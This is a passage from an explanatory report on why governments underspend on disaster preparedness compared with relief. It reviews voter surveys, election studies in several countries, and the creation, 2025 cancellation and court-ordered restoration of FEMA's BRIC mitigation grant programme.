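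The proof, however, assumes that the cost of prevention equals the average risk, so an uninformed incumbent does equally well whether or not they act. Fishman and Klunover acknowledge that without this assumption, either backward-looking or forward-looking voters can do better. If prevention in the same example cost 10% of the loss, backward-looking voters would score 0.85. Forward-looking voters would score 0.90 if every incumbent acted and 0.80 if none did. The model therefore shows that outcome-based voting can improve policy, but not that it usually does.

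### Whether people prefer relief when they can see both options

The models show that voters could give no credit for preparedness even if they don't dislike it. Researchers test this more directly in survey experiments, where they describe the options and ask people to choose.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The sample broadly matched the adult population. Among the 873 people who received no extra information, the median answer was to give about 48% to preparedness, and the mean was $44.4 million. Bechtel and Mannino stress that the median is significantly below half. It is more striking how far it is above actual spending. By their count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which leaves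 preparedness with about 3% of the total. (Their ratio is higher than Healy and Malhotra's 16 to 1 partly because it covers a longer period.)

The 48% figure is only a rough measure of what people want. People who have never thought about a budget may divide it roughly in half because that seems fair and they give up nothing by doing so. But the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for relief. Later surveys by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short found majority support for prevention in both parties, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

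*Prevention or relief?* (2026), a study from Stony Brook University, reached a similar result by a different method. American participants read about a fictional community facing a flood, whose residents either did or did not cooperate with the government, and rated a policy of either prevention or relief. Participants did not support relief more than prevention. When the residents were uncooperative, support for relief fell but support for prevention did not, so participants preferred prevention. People seem to consider whether recipients deserve help when they judge relief, but not when they judge prevention.

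Kim's poster *Prevention or Relief?* gives more detail on the design of what appears to be an earlier version of the experiment. Kim recruited 397 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some read that a flood would cause at least $100 million of damage and that the governor proposed an $80 million tax for a drainage canal. Others read that the flood had already happened and that the tax would pay for repairs. In both cases the average taxpayer would pay about $100. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for the policy on a scale from −2 to +2. With only about 200 people rating each policy, the experiment could easily have missed a quarter-point preference for relief. It also removed most of the usual obstacles to prevention, since participants knew that the flood was coming and what the money would buy. The experiment is therefore good evidence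 against a strong preference for relief, but it provides little evidence about how people vote when they are unsure whether a disaster will happen or what the money would buy.

Politicians may misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to a policy brief based on the study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about relief. A legislator with this belief would underspend even if voters were ready to reward preparedness. However, people who are interested in preparedness may not vote for the legislators who propose it, so legislators could misjudge public opinion and still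 be right that preparedness wouldn't win them votes.

### Patience and experience

Bechtel and Mannino's survey gives some support to the idea that voters discount the future. Roughly the most patient third of respondents gave preparedness about 2 percentage points more of the budget than the least patient group did. Their support for a proposed flood-control dam was also 6 to 7 points higher on a scale from 10 to 100. But even impatient respondents gave preparedness far more of the budget than the government does. These differences between patient and impatient people are also correlations, so something else that patient people have in common could explain them.

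Experience of disasters made no detectable difference to how much respondents gave preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino measured experience in two ways, by asking respondents how disasters had affected their households and by matching their counties to records of damage and injuries. On the first measure, the most affected respondents gave preparedness only 0.6 points more than the least affected, and an effect above about 2.5 points is unlikely. People who expected a future disaster in their county did not give preparedness more either.

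This weakens the idea that voters neglect preparedness because they have never experienced the danger. It does not test whether voters would reward protection they had seen work, because these respondents had mostly experienced harm. Someone whose house has flooded may still not know how much damage a levee would have prevented.

### What information changes

Bechtel and Mannino tested that possibility by having one randomly chosen group read that more preparedness could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the group with no extra information, a rise of about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly $3.5 million to $7 million. Reading about the kinds of relief the government can provide hardly changed another group's answers. People already seem to have relief in mind when they think about disasters.

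The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans. It was larger among people less willing to pay for environmental protection, at $7.6 million compared with $3.1 million for the rest, as one would expect if the information corrected a mistaken belief, since environmentalists may already have known that prevention saves money. But the message was very strong. Respondents were told outright that preparedness was much cheaper than relief, with a saving of 93%, yet they moved only about a twentieth of the budget. They also answered immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade.

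The dam question tested whether cost affects support. All respondents read that the river flooded about once in ten years and that the dam would reduce the damage by $20 million each time. The dam's cost was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was 62.9 at the highest cost and 4.8 points higher at the lowest. If the dam lasted 50 years, its benefit-cost ratio at a 7% discount rate would be about 2 at the highest cost and 14 at the lowest. A sevenfold difference in value for money therefore changed support only slightly, so a higher measured return alone would probably win preparedness few extra supporters.

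### Rewards for effort and for results

Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi comes closer to an election, because respondents had to choose between candidates. In November 2018, interviewers visited 36 villages in a region that floods almost every year. They showed 810 people six pairs of hypothetical candidates for parliament and asked which candidate in each pair they would vote for. Each candidate had a randomly chosen record on a recent flood, covering preparedness, relief, visits to the site, requests for outside help and corruption. Because the records were random, Hartmann could estimate how much each item changed a candidate's chance of being chosen.

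| Candidate's record | Change in chance of being chosen, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Preparedness plan limited the flood damage | +11 |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 |
| Asked outside funders for help | +12 |
| Visited the site and talked to victims | +16 |
| Convicted of embezzling humanitarian aid | −24 |
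| Convicted of vote buying | −17 |

Respondents rewarded effort on relief significantly more than effort on preparedness, but they rewarded a successful plan about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters value effective preparedness but doubt that preparedness efforts will succeed.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, although a donation is a poor measure of effective relief. The second half is weaker. Every candidate's record stated whether the preparedness plan had limited the damage. If low expectations were the only reason for the small reward for effort, the gap between 5 and 9 points should have disappeared once people knew the result. Respondents may have liked candidates who turned up after the flood, which would also explain why a visit earned more than anything else. Hartmann also had not registered the hypothesis about effectiveness before collecting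 the data.

Another result does suggest that expectations matter. Respondents who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had produced a successful plan gave more credit for preparedness effort, while those who saw more failures gave less. Hartmann treats this as suggestive because the analysis was also unplanned. If it is right, low expectations could sustain themselves, because politicians who expect no credit will build little, so voters will see few successes.

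The experiments give less support to the idea that voters suspect waste, but they have barely tested it. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, people with high political trust were no more favourable to the dam than people with low trust. In Malawi, a conviction for embezzlement did not reduce the support a candidate gained by working on a preparedness plan. Hartmann takes this as evidence that fear of corruption does not explain why the gain was small. But respondents knew each candidate's record and knew that the flood had come, whereas voters in Gailmard and Patty's model are distrustful because they don't know whether the politician is honest or the project is needed. A fairer test would describe the same politician and flood wall to two groups, and give only one of them an independent assessment showing that the town needed the wall. If distrust is the reason preparedness earns no votes,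 the assessment should increase support for the politician as well as for the wall.

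## 2011 to 2026: What later elections and surveys found

Since 2011, researchers have studied elections in several countries, mostly to learn whether disaster relief wins votes. These studies can show how people vote after a real disaster, which survey experiments cannot. Relief often does win votes, but the reward seems to depend on when the disaster strikes and whether voters know who is responsible for the response. Few of the studies look at preparedness. The main evidence that voters want preparedness comes from two American surveys, whose results seem to contradict how people have voted.

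### The Elbe flood of 2002

In August 2002, five weeks before a German federal election, the Elbe reached its highest recorded level in Dresden. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government, led by the Social Democrats, sent about 45,000 soldiers to the flooded regions, started paying victims €500 each within days and created a €7.1 billion relief fund, the largest in German history. Schröder narrowly won the election, which many people had expected him to lose.

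Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), compared the 29 electoral districts that the flood affected with the other 270 to estimate how many votes the response earned. Between 1998 and 2002 the Social Democrats gained just over 4 percentage points in the affected districts and lost nearly 3 elsewhere, a difference of 7.1 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the flood the party's vote share would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Between 1994 and 1998 it had risen by about 4.6 points in both. The table shows the estimated effect at each election, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

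| Election | Effect on the Social Democrats' vote, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, before the flood | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| 2002 | 7.1 | 6.2 to 8.1 |
| 2005 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 2009 | 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.6 |

About a quarter of the reward lasted three years. The estimated effect in 2009 falls to 0.7 points with a full set of controls, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

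All but two of the affected districts were in eastern Germany, so anything else that won over eastern voters that summer could look like gratitude for relief. The flood response is a more likely explanation than the obvious alternative, Schröder's opposition to war in Iraq. Most voters across Germany shared his view on the war, and monthly polls show that support for his party followed similar paths in flooded and dry regions until the flood in August. The response may have won the party less support in western Germany, however. Neugart and Rode (2018), who used aerial and satellite maps of the flood, found that the party's gain was 0.9 to 2.5 points larger in flooded eastern municipalities than in flooded western ones.

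Bechtel and Hainmueller treat their estimate as an upper limit on how many votes relief can win, because this response was unusually large, came just before an election and clearly came from the national government. The relief fund covered 78% of the direct damage, compared with an average of about 45% for major floods and earthquakes worldwide in the 1990s. The relief cost about €61,000 per vote gained, or roughly €50,000 if the votes retained in 2005 are included.

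How quickly gratitude fades also matters for preparedness, because a levee may prevent damage for fifty years. If voters forget who built it as quickly as they forgot who sent the soldiers, its builders will lose most of the credit before most of the benefits arrive.

### Presidents, governors and refused requests

American disaster declarations make responsibility unusually clear, because a governor has to ask for federal help and the president alone decides whether to grant it. Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), used this procedure to study county results in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Both officials lost votes where severe weather did more damage. Governors who requested help gained votes whether or not the president granted it, while presidents gained votes when they granted a request and lost votes when they refused. The effects of these requests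 and decisions were much larger than the effect of the damage itself.

A refused request brings no federal money, so voters seem to reward a governor for asking, not only for the money. This counts against the view of the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that voters blindly punish incumbents for misfortunes such as droughts and shark attacks. Voters do punish bad luck, but Gasper and Reeves found that they respond more strongly to what officials do about it.

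Presidents grant more disaster declarations to states that matter for re-election, so they may also refuse more requests where they have little support to lose. Some of voters' apparent punishment of presidents for refusals could therefore have other causes.

Responsibility for preparedness is harder to trace. A federal mitigation grant usually passes through FEMA, a state agency and a town, each of which may pay part of the cost. Even voters as attentive as those in this study would struggle to know which of them to credit.

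### When relief earns few votes or none

Timing explains part of the variation between studies. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) combined records of rainfall, relief and elections in India. Voters punished ruling parties for extreme weather, but less when the government responded vigorously. They seemed to react only to weather and relief in the year before the election. Governments also appeared to be more generous in election years, as one would expect if they knew this.

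*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, which covers more than 10,000 candidacies in mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021, found an even shorter memory among American voters. A disaster in the same quarter as the election raised an incumbent mayor's vote share by more than 6 percentage points, while earlier disasters had no detectable effect. Relief money is unlikely to have caused most of this gain, because rebuilding grants take more than a few months to arrive. Voters may instead have rallied behind a visible leader. Disasters before an election also reduced turnout by an average of 1.4 points, so part of the gain could come from a change in who voted. The study is a single-author preprint, but its result helps explain why the Elbe response helped the German government so much in the September 2002 election.

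Relief can also fail to win votes. In Brazil, *Money Isn't Everything* compared places that did and did not receive aid after disasters. The aid did little to increase trust in politicians or change how people intended to vote, and it did not significantly help mayors at elections. The preprint suggests that Brazilians may not know whom to credit, since in surveys they are less certain about who is responsible than people in most other countries in the Americas. That explanation would fit the US evidence on disaster declarations, but a difference between countries could have many other causes.

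Turkey held a general election in May 2023, three months after earthquakes had killed more than 50,000 people. Demirdogen and Olhan (2025) found in *Fifty-four thousand deaths, zero electoral impact* that the earthquakes had no overall effect on the vote. Voters may still have reacted to them, with anger about the destruction cancelling out gratitude for relief. But if a government loses no votes overall even after a disaster on this scale, the prospect of punishment gives it little reason to strengthen buildings beforehand.

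These differences could be used to test the electoral explanation for low preparedness spending. If governments favour relief because it wins votes, they should favour it less in countries where it doesn't win votes.

### Elections in which preparedness mattered

The best evidence that voters actually reward preparedness comes from Mexico City. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) studied a government programme that helped households withstand water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it gave the governing party more support than similar neighbourhoods that did not, in elections for both president and head of the city government. The programme was means-tested, so the party might have done better in those places anyway if it was gaining support among poorer voters. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez tried to rule this out by comparing changes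 over time in similar neighbourhoods.

The programme helped individual households. Healy and Malhotra had too little data to tell whether such preparedness earns votes, but the Mexican result suggests it can. The result is weaker evidence about levees or building inspections, because households notice in every shortage that they can rely less on poor water sources, while a levee may go untested for decades.

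California temporarily stopped insurers from refusing to renew home insurance in areas exposed to wildfire. According to *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities*, a preprint, this won incumbents no extra votes overall. They gained modestly where few households had lost their insurance before, but not where losing insurance had been a chronic problem. The preprint attributes this to voters judging whether a measure is enough for the danger they face. The moratorium did not make houses less likely to burn, so the result is weak evidence about how voters respond to mitigation. But if the explanation is right, governments will win the fewest votes for preparedness in the places with the worst record of harm, which often need it most.

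A flood may also lead voters to judge earlier preparations. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Arceneaux and Stein (2006) of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents thought government policy had made their neighbourhood either more or less prepared, and their views were associated with opposition to the mayor. This association may have arisen because people who already disliked the mayor blamed him for poor preparations. A better test would compare votes in protected and unprotected places after the same storm. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) examines the role of prevention policies in how voters respond to disasters.

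### Two national surveys on prevention and relief

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how they voted, while Gilens and colleagues asked people directly in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They recruited participants by quota rather than at random and weighted the answers to match the population. They used the word "prevention" for all preparedness and asked about epidemics as well as natural disasters.

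When the 2021 survey asked whether the government should prioritise disaster prevention or relief, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. The difference was much smaller when people could support more spending on both. After a reminder that higher spending might require higher taxes, 29% wanted "much more" spending on prevention and 22% on relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no change, average support was 0.72 for prevention and 0.68 for relief.

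Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters, people with little trust in government and people who saw little need for experts also put prevention first. Support for spending more on it was lower in these groups, at close to half. Many people therefore want the government to change its priorities but not to spend more.

The wording of the main question probably raised support for prevention. Respondents chose between spending ahead "to prevent future natural and public health disasters" and spending to respond after they occur. The question implies that the money would work, although nobody can prevent a hurricane and a levee may fail. Hartmann's experiment in Malawi had already found that voters reward successful preparedness far more than effort alone. A fairer question would offer a smaller chance of severe damage rather than no disaster at all.

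Public support also depends on the topic. Verasight's *Local government climate adaptation has slim-majority support*, a poll of 2,000 American adults in September 2023, found that 52% supported local efforts to adapt to climate change, 20% opposed them and the rest were neutral. Many of those efforts would be flood or fire protection described as climate adaptation.

Gilens and colleagues ran the second survey partly to check whether the pandemic had inflated support in 2021. The share wanting more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 percentage points, and the share putting prevention first had fallen by 5.4 points. The pandemic may therefore explain some of the original support, but most of it remained.

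### How firm the preference is

The 2021 survey also tested whether arguments could change people's minds. Participants rated nine reasons for prioritising prevention and ten for prioritising relief, in random order, and said after each set whether they agreed with that priority. Agreement with prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had already read the arguments for relief. The corresponding figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Gilens and colleagues conclude that support for prevention is stable, because opposing arguments reduced support for both priorities by similar amounts.

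But the two statements contradict each other, and average agreement with each was above the midpoint of 0.5. Some people must have agreed with whichever priority they had just seen defended. This tendency should raise both figures, so prevention's lead of 17 to 19 points is still informative, but the absolute level of support is less reliable.

One argument for relief was that prevention money is easier to misspend because its results are harder to see. People rated this argument 0.52 on average, roughly midway between "a fair reason" and "a good reason". Gilens and colleagues take this as a sign that corruption is not a major worry, although the argument was the fourth most persuasive of the ten for relief. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model also distrust particular projects, not prevention in general.

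Before prevention or relief was mentioned, respondents gave their thoughts on disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention unprompted and 33% brought up relief. People who mentioned prevention were 11 points more likely to put it first later, so their answers reflected something they already believed. The percentages are approximate because a keyword program classified most answers. It counted words such as "improve" and "faster" as signs of prevention, though they could equally describe better relief. In tests, the program was about 90% accurate at identifying prevention.

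### Governors who raise taxes to prepare

In the part of the survey most like an election, respondents were asked to imagine a governor seeking a second term. They rated four versions of the governor, who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. Any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. The scores run from 0 ("definitely would not vote") to 1 ("definitely would vote").

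| Governor's record | Prevention | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Increased spending | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Did not increase spending | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gain from increasing it | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Gilens and colleagues estimated that the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief, after adjusting for whether people had supported the governor before. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention spending and 1.5 points with relief spending.

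Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in county elections. But the experiment removes several advantages that relief has in practice. Nobody saw flooded houses or received a cheque, and the governor had no party, opponent or position on other issues. Everyone also learned exactly what the governor had spent money on. The result suggests how voters might respond if they knew about preparedness spending and had little else to consider.

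### Ballot measures on preparedness

Referendums are a stronger test because voters decide whether to commit real money. Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for state ballot measures devoted to natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, and found 12. State legislatures put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the 11 (82%) passed. Of the 1,895 measures on all subjects that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2016, 75% passed.

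With only 11 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Two of the cases are also doubtful. Louisiana's successful 2020 measure let the state use its budget reserve for the costs of federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief than preparedness. Missouri's 2000 measure created a reserve that could also cover falls in tax revenue. Without these two, seven of the remaining nine measures passed, or 78%, so the conclusion stays the same.

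Several of the successful measures were expensive. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4 billion for levees and other flood defences. In 2019, 78% of Texas voters approved about $800 million for flood projects. But these votes came soon after Hurricanes Katrina and Harvey, when support may have been unusually high. In 2024, California voters backed investment in climate resilience, according to The Daily Climate's *Climate voters influenced local races despite a Trump victory*.

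Legislatures and campaigners also avoid votes they expect to lose. In 2018 voters in Los Angeles County approved a tax on paved surfaces to pay for storm-water works, but supporters had abandoned a similar proposal in 2013 because of strong opposition, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current politics. Lists of ballot measures leave out abandoned proposals, so a success rate near 80% does not mean that voters would approve 80% of the projects a state might propose. Comparing success rates between kinds of referendum is still useful, because the lists for other kinds leave out abandoned proposals too.

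### What legislators believe about voters

If preparedness is this popular, politicians are missing an opportunity. They may underestimate public interest in it, as Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found among state legislators. Gilens and colleagues note that the same study found legislators give more weight to public support for relief than to public support for preparedness. Similarly, the 2035 Initiative reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief. Correcting legislators' beliefs about public opinion would therefore remove only part of the bias toward relief.

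In the same study, members of the public saw how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the cost of past disasters. On average, they wanted about six times as much spent on each. That is evidence of broad support but a poor guide to priorities, because increasing both budgets sixfold would leave the balance between them unchanged. It also suggests many people were not thinking about who would pay.

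Nicholas Short, a co-author of the national surveys, told Georgia Tech that officials are wrong to expect voters to ignore or punish spending on prevention. He added that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are hard to meet, because voters often cannot tell whether a flood wall is wasteful and an official cannot guarantee the other party's support.

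### Wanting preparedness without rewarding it

The surveys and the election results can both be right, because voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of. The votes that a policy earns depend roughly on three quantities:

votes gained = share of voters who learn of it × share of those who credit the incumbent × effect on each of them

Suppose the governor experiment measured the last quantity correctly, at 9.9 points for preparedness and 1.5 for relief. If 40% of voters learn of the relief and credit the governor for it, the governor gains 0.6 points. If only 4% learn of the preparedness and credit the governor, the gain is 0.4 points. Relief then wins more votes, even though informed voters care much more about preparedness. This happens whenever the share of voters who know about relief and credit the incumbent is more than about seven times the share who do so for preparedness.

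A gap that large is plausible. Reporters cover disasters and tend to focus on the immediate damage, while few people hear about a grant for larger drains. Publicity can affect politicians too. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022) in which local officials who learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure became more willing to support repairs that needed a large tax increase.

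Healy and Malhotra's results limit how much this explanation can account for. At the top of their 95% interval, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 a head gains the president's party about 0.12 points. If informed voters responded by 9.9 points, no more than about 1.2% of voters could have known about the spending and credited the president. A share that low may be right for a grant to a state agency, but it is more likely that the survey also exaggerates how strongly people would respond. If the true effect on informed voters were 2 points, up to 6% could have known.

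### Whether survey support is cheap talk

Sceptics can object that survey respondents don't have to pay taxes for the prevention they support, and that few people would argue with the proverb "prevention is better than cure". Gilens and colleagues reply that people mention prevention without prompting, still prefer it after reading opposing arguments and vote for it in referendums. They also found a poll taken about two weeks before California's 2006 vote, in which 60% of likely voters with an opinion supported the flood measure. The measure passed with 64%, which is a close match, but this is the only such poll they found.

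The referendums are good evidence that people want preparedness, but they do not show that people care enough about it to change their vote for a politician. A voter who would gladly approve a levee in a referendum on that project alone may never consider it when choosing a governor, because that choice also involves taxes, schools and party loyalty.

A field experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would find mayors seeking re-election who had recently funded flood protection, and send leaflets to randomly chosen precincts explaining what each mayor had built, what it cost and who had paid for it. Other precincts would receive leaflets on an unrelated subject. If lack of information is the obstacle, the mayors should do better where voters learned about the work. If voters express support in surveys but don't act on it when they vote, the leaflets should make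 no difference. A third group could receive the same leaflets with an independent assessment of the work added, to test whether distrust is the obstacle.

Researchers can test whether voters value preparedness without using leaflets by studying places where the president refused mitigation money, as in Oregon in 2026. If voters care as much about preparedness as about relief and hear about the refusal, the president's party should lose votes there, as Gasper and Reeves found when presidents refused relief. It should do worse than in similar places that received both relief and mitigation money.

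## 2018 to 2026: A federal mitigation programme created, cancelled and restored

If preparedness wins politicians few votes, Congress can try to protect it by making its funding automatic instead of approving it each year. Congress did this in 2018 by tying mitigation money to federal spending on disaster relief. FEMA used the money for a new programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which became its largest source of pre-disaster mitigation grants. FEMA cancelled BRIC in April 2025 and reopened it under a court order a year later.

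### How the set-aside works

The Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018 allows the president to set aside money for mitigation from FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund after each major disaster. The limit is 6% of what the government expects to pay in most kinds of grant for that disaster, including public repairs, debris removal and aid to households:

maximum set-aside = 6% × estimated federal grants for the disaster

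A hurricane that leads to $10 billion of these grants can therefore add $600 million to the mitigation fund.

Funding a large programme takes a great deal of disaster relief. FEMA offered $2.295 billion in BRIC grants in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). Of this, $200 million came from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which gave BRIC a separate $1 billion over five years. At the full rate of 6%, producing the remaining $2.095 billion would take about $34.9 billion of relief grants. FEMA can offer money later than it sets it aside, so this is not an estimate of relief in 2022 itself. The total was probably so large because the pandemic had led to a major disaster declaration in every state.

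The set-aside addresses two of the reasons for low preparedness spending. Members of Congress do not have to defend mitigation as a separate item, because every vote for relief can also fund some mitigation. The money also does not have to compete with schools or roads, because it comes from a fund that has received special treatment under the budget caps. Unlike the older post-disaster grants, BRIC did not require a new disaster. A state qualified if it had received a major disaster declaration in the previous seven years, and every state had received one for the pandemic.

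The formula still makes preparedness funding depend on relief spending. The fund grows after bad years and would shrink if mitigation reduced damage. Even at the full 6%, the government spends almost $17 on relief for each dollar it sets aside. That is close to the 16-to-1 ratio that Healy and Malhotra found for 1985 to 2004, although BRIC came on top of other mitigation grants. The act also says that the president "may" set the money aside, wording that mattered when the programme was cancelled in 2025.

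### Four rounds of grants

Before BRIC, most mitigation money arrived after a disaster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined more than $11 billion of FEMA mitigation grants from fiscal 2010 to 2018. Its report *Disaster Resilience* (2021) found that about 88% came from post-disaster programmes. Grants made before disasters therefore averaged roughly $150 million a year. BRIC offered an average of $1.2 billion a year in its first four rounds, about eight times as much.

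The table shows what happened to that money. "Selected" means FEMA had chosen a project for further review, and "obligated" means it had legally committed the money.

| Fiscal year | Offered | Requested | Selected | Obligated by 29 March 2026 | Obligated share of selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million | 51% |
| 2021 | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million | 37% |
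| 2022 | $2.295 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million | 16% |
| 2023 | $1 billion | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **$4.795 billion** | **$15.7 billion** | **$4.62 billion** | **$1.0 billion** | **22%** |

Demand was strong throughout, but delivery was slow even before the cancellation. In a report of September 2026, GAO found that by March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, reimbursed only $62 million and closed 37 projects, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). Another 700 or so applications, worth $2.2 billion, were awaiting a decision. (The $2.5 billion is much more than the $1.0 billion in the table, probably because GAO counted the full value of each project while FEMA commits money to many projects one phase at a time.)

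Few projects had finished after four rounds, partly because FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. Towns also needed permits and other approvals before they could sign a grant agreement, and large drainage works take years to design and build. FEMA pays only after a town has spent its own money, so the $62 million it had paid out understates the work done. But that was about 1% of the money offered, and the programme was still protecting few people.

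Small and rural communities had particular trouble getting grants. *How FEMA Can Build Rural Resilience Through Disaster Preparedness*, a report from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, concluded that early BRIC money was not reaching the rural places most exposed to climate risk and least able to prepare. State and local officials had already told GAO that FEMA's mitigation applications were complex and lengthy, which puts a village without a grant writer at a disadvantage.

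### The cancellation and the lawsuit

On 2 April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, FEMA's acting head, ordered staff to cancel BRIC's fiscal 2024 round, for which the agency had offered $750 million in January, and to make no awards to projects already selected. Two days later FEMA announced that it was ending the programme. It planned to return about $882 million from the infrastructure act to the Treasury or leave it for Congress to reassign, and to put the rest back into the Disaster Relief Fund.

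The cancellation halted roughly $3.6 billion of planned spending and affected nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News. One was in Highlands, a New Jersey borough of about 5,000 people where Hurricane Sandy had left eight feet of water on the main street. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes a $16 million plan there for storm drains, pumps and a basin under a sports field. FEMA had told Highlands in 2024 that it would receive $12 million, nearly as much as the borough's annual budget. None of the money had arrived when FEMA cancelled the programme, so the borough began splitting the plan into parts and looking for ways to fund each one.

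FEMA also tried to turn preparedness money back into relief money. In its accounts for June 2025, it reversed $4.071 billion of the set-aside for mitigation before disasters (Congressional Research Service, 2025), leaving less than $800 million.

Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's new acting head, David Richardson, told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, although in May he had written to the homeland security secretary that FEMA had begun closing it. On 5 August Richard Stearns, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, issued a preliminary injunction barring the government from spending BRIC money on anything else while the case continued. FEMA then returned the $4 billion to the mitigation fund.

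On 11 December the judge ruled for the states, by then 22 of them and the District of Columbia. Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, gave three reasons why the cancellation was unlawful:

- A law forbids the government from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without permission from Congress, and mitigation is one of those functions.
- The 2024 appropriations act bars agencies from moving money within an appropriation to increase one grant programme and decrease another. FEMA had tried to move BRIC money to post-disaster grants.
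- The Stafford Act guarantees each state a small minimum of mitigation funding every year, and the infrastructure act requires FEMA to make $200 million available annually. FEMA had done neither for fiscal 2024 or 2025.

The government had argued that the 2018 act allowed the transfer because the act bars the set-aside from reducing the money available for relief. Stearns rejected this reading as nonsensical. Money spent on mitigation cannot also go to relief, so under the government's reading FEMA could never spend the set-aside on mitigation.

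FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so in February 2026 the states returned to court. On 6 March Stearns gave FEMA 14 days to report the status of every BRIC project in the states that had sued and 21 days to reopen applications. FEMA reopened applications on 25 March, two days before the deadline, with $1 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined.

### Waste, politics and the six-to-one figure

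FEMA justified the cancellation by calling BRIC "wasteful and ineffective" and politicised. After the ruling, a spokesperson said the Biden administration had used BRIC as a "green new deal slush fund", according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* (2025). The programme's priorities had changed under President Biden. Its 2022 rules aimed to direct 40% of the benefits to disadvantaged communities and favoured projects that allowed for future climate change, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *President Trump, FEMA Threatened to Cancel Funding Programs* (2025).

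Those rules are open to reasonable political disagreement, but they do not show that the money was wasted. A drain designed for heavier rain may be a better investment, and projects still had to pass FEMA's cost-effectiveness test. The charge of bureaucracy has much stronger support, given how little FEMA had paid out. But cancelling the programme was a poor way to fix the delays, because towns lost another year and some had to redo their plans. Chris Currie, who led GAO's work on BRIC, said that FEMA made the decision "pretty haphazardly and quickly", according to CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*.

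According to Bloomberg Government, the states' complaint applied the six-to-one estimate to BRIC itself. That goes beyond the evidence, because the National Institute of Building Sciences studied only grants made before BRIC existed. Only 37 BRIC projects had closed by March 2025, so nobody could yet measure what the programme had saved. Based on the older estimates, many of the projects were still probably worth building, especially the flood works.

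Republicans and Democrats opposed the cancellation, and members of Congress introduced several bills to save the programme. FEMA soon returned to the economic argument, stating when it reopened applications that BRIC aimed to shift federal investment away from "reactive post-disaster spending".

### What FEMA had awarded by late 2026

When FEMA reopened the programme, it stopped paying for local mitigation plans and for direct technical help, which small towns may find hard to replace. It also capped how much any one recipient could win and gave priority to new applicants and poor communities, which could help some places that earlier rounds had missed.

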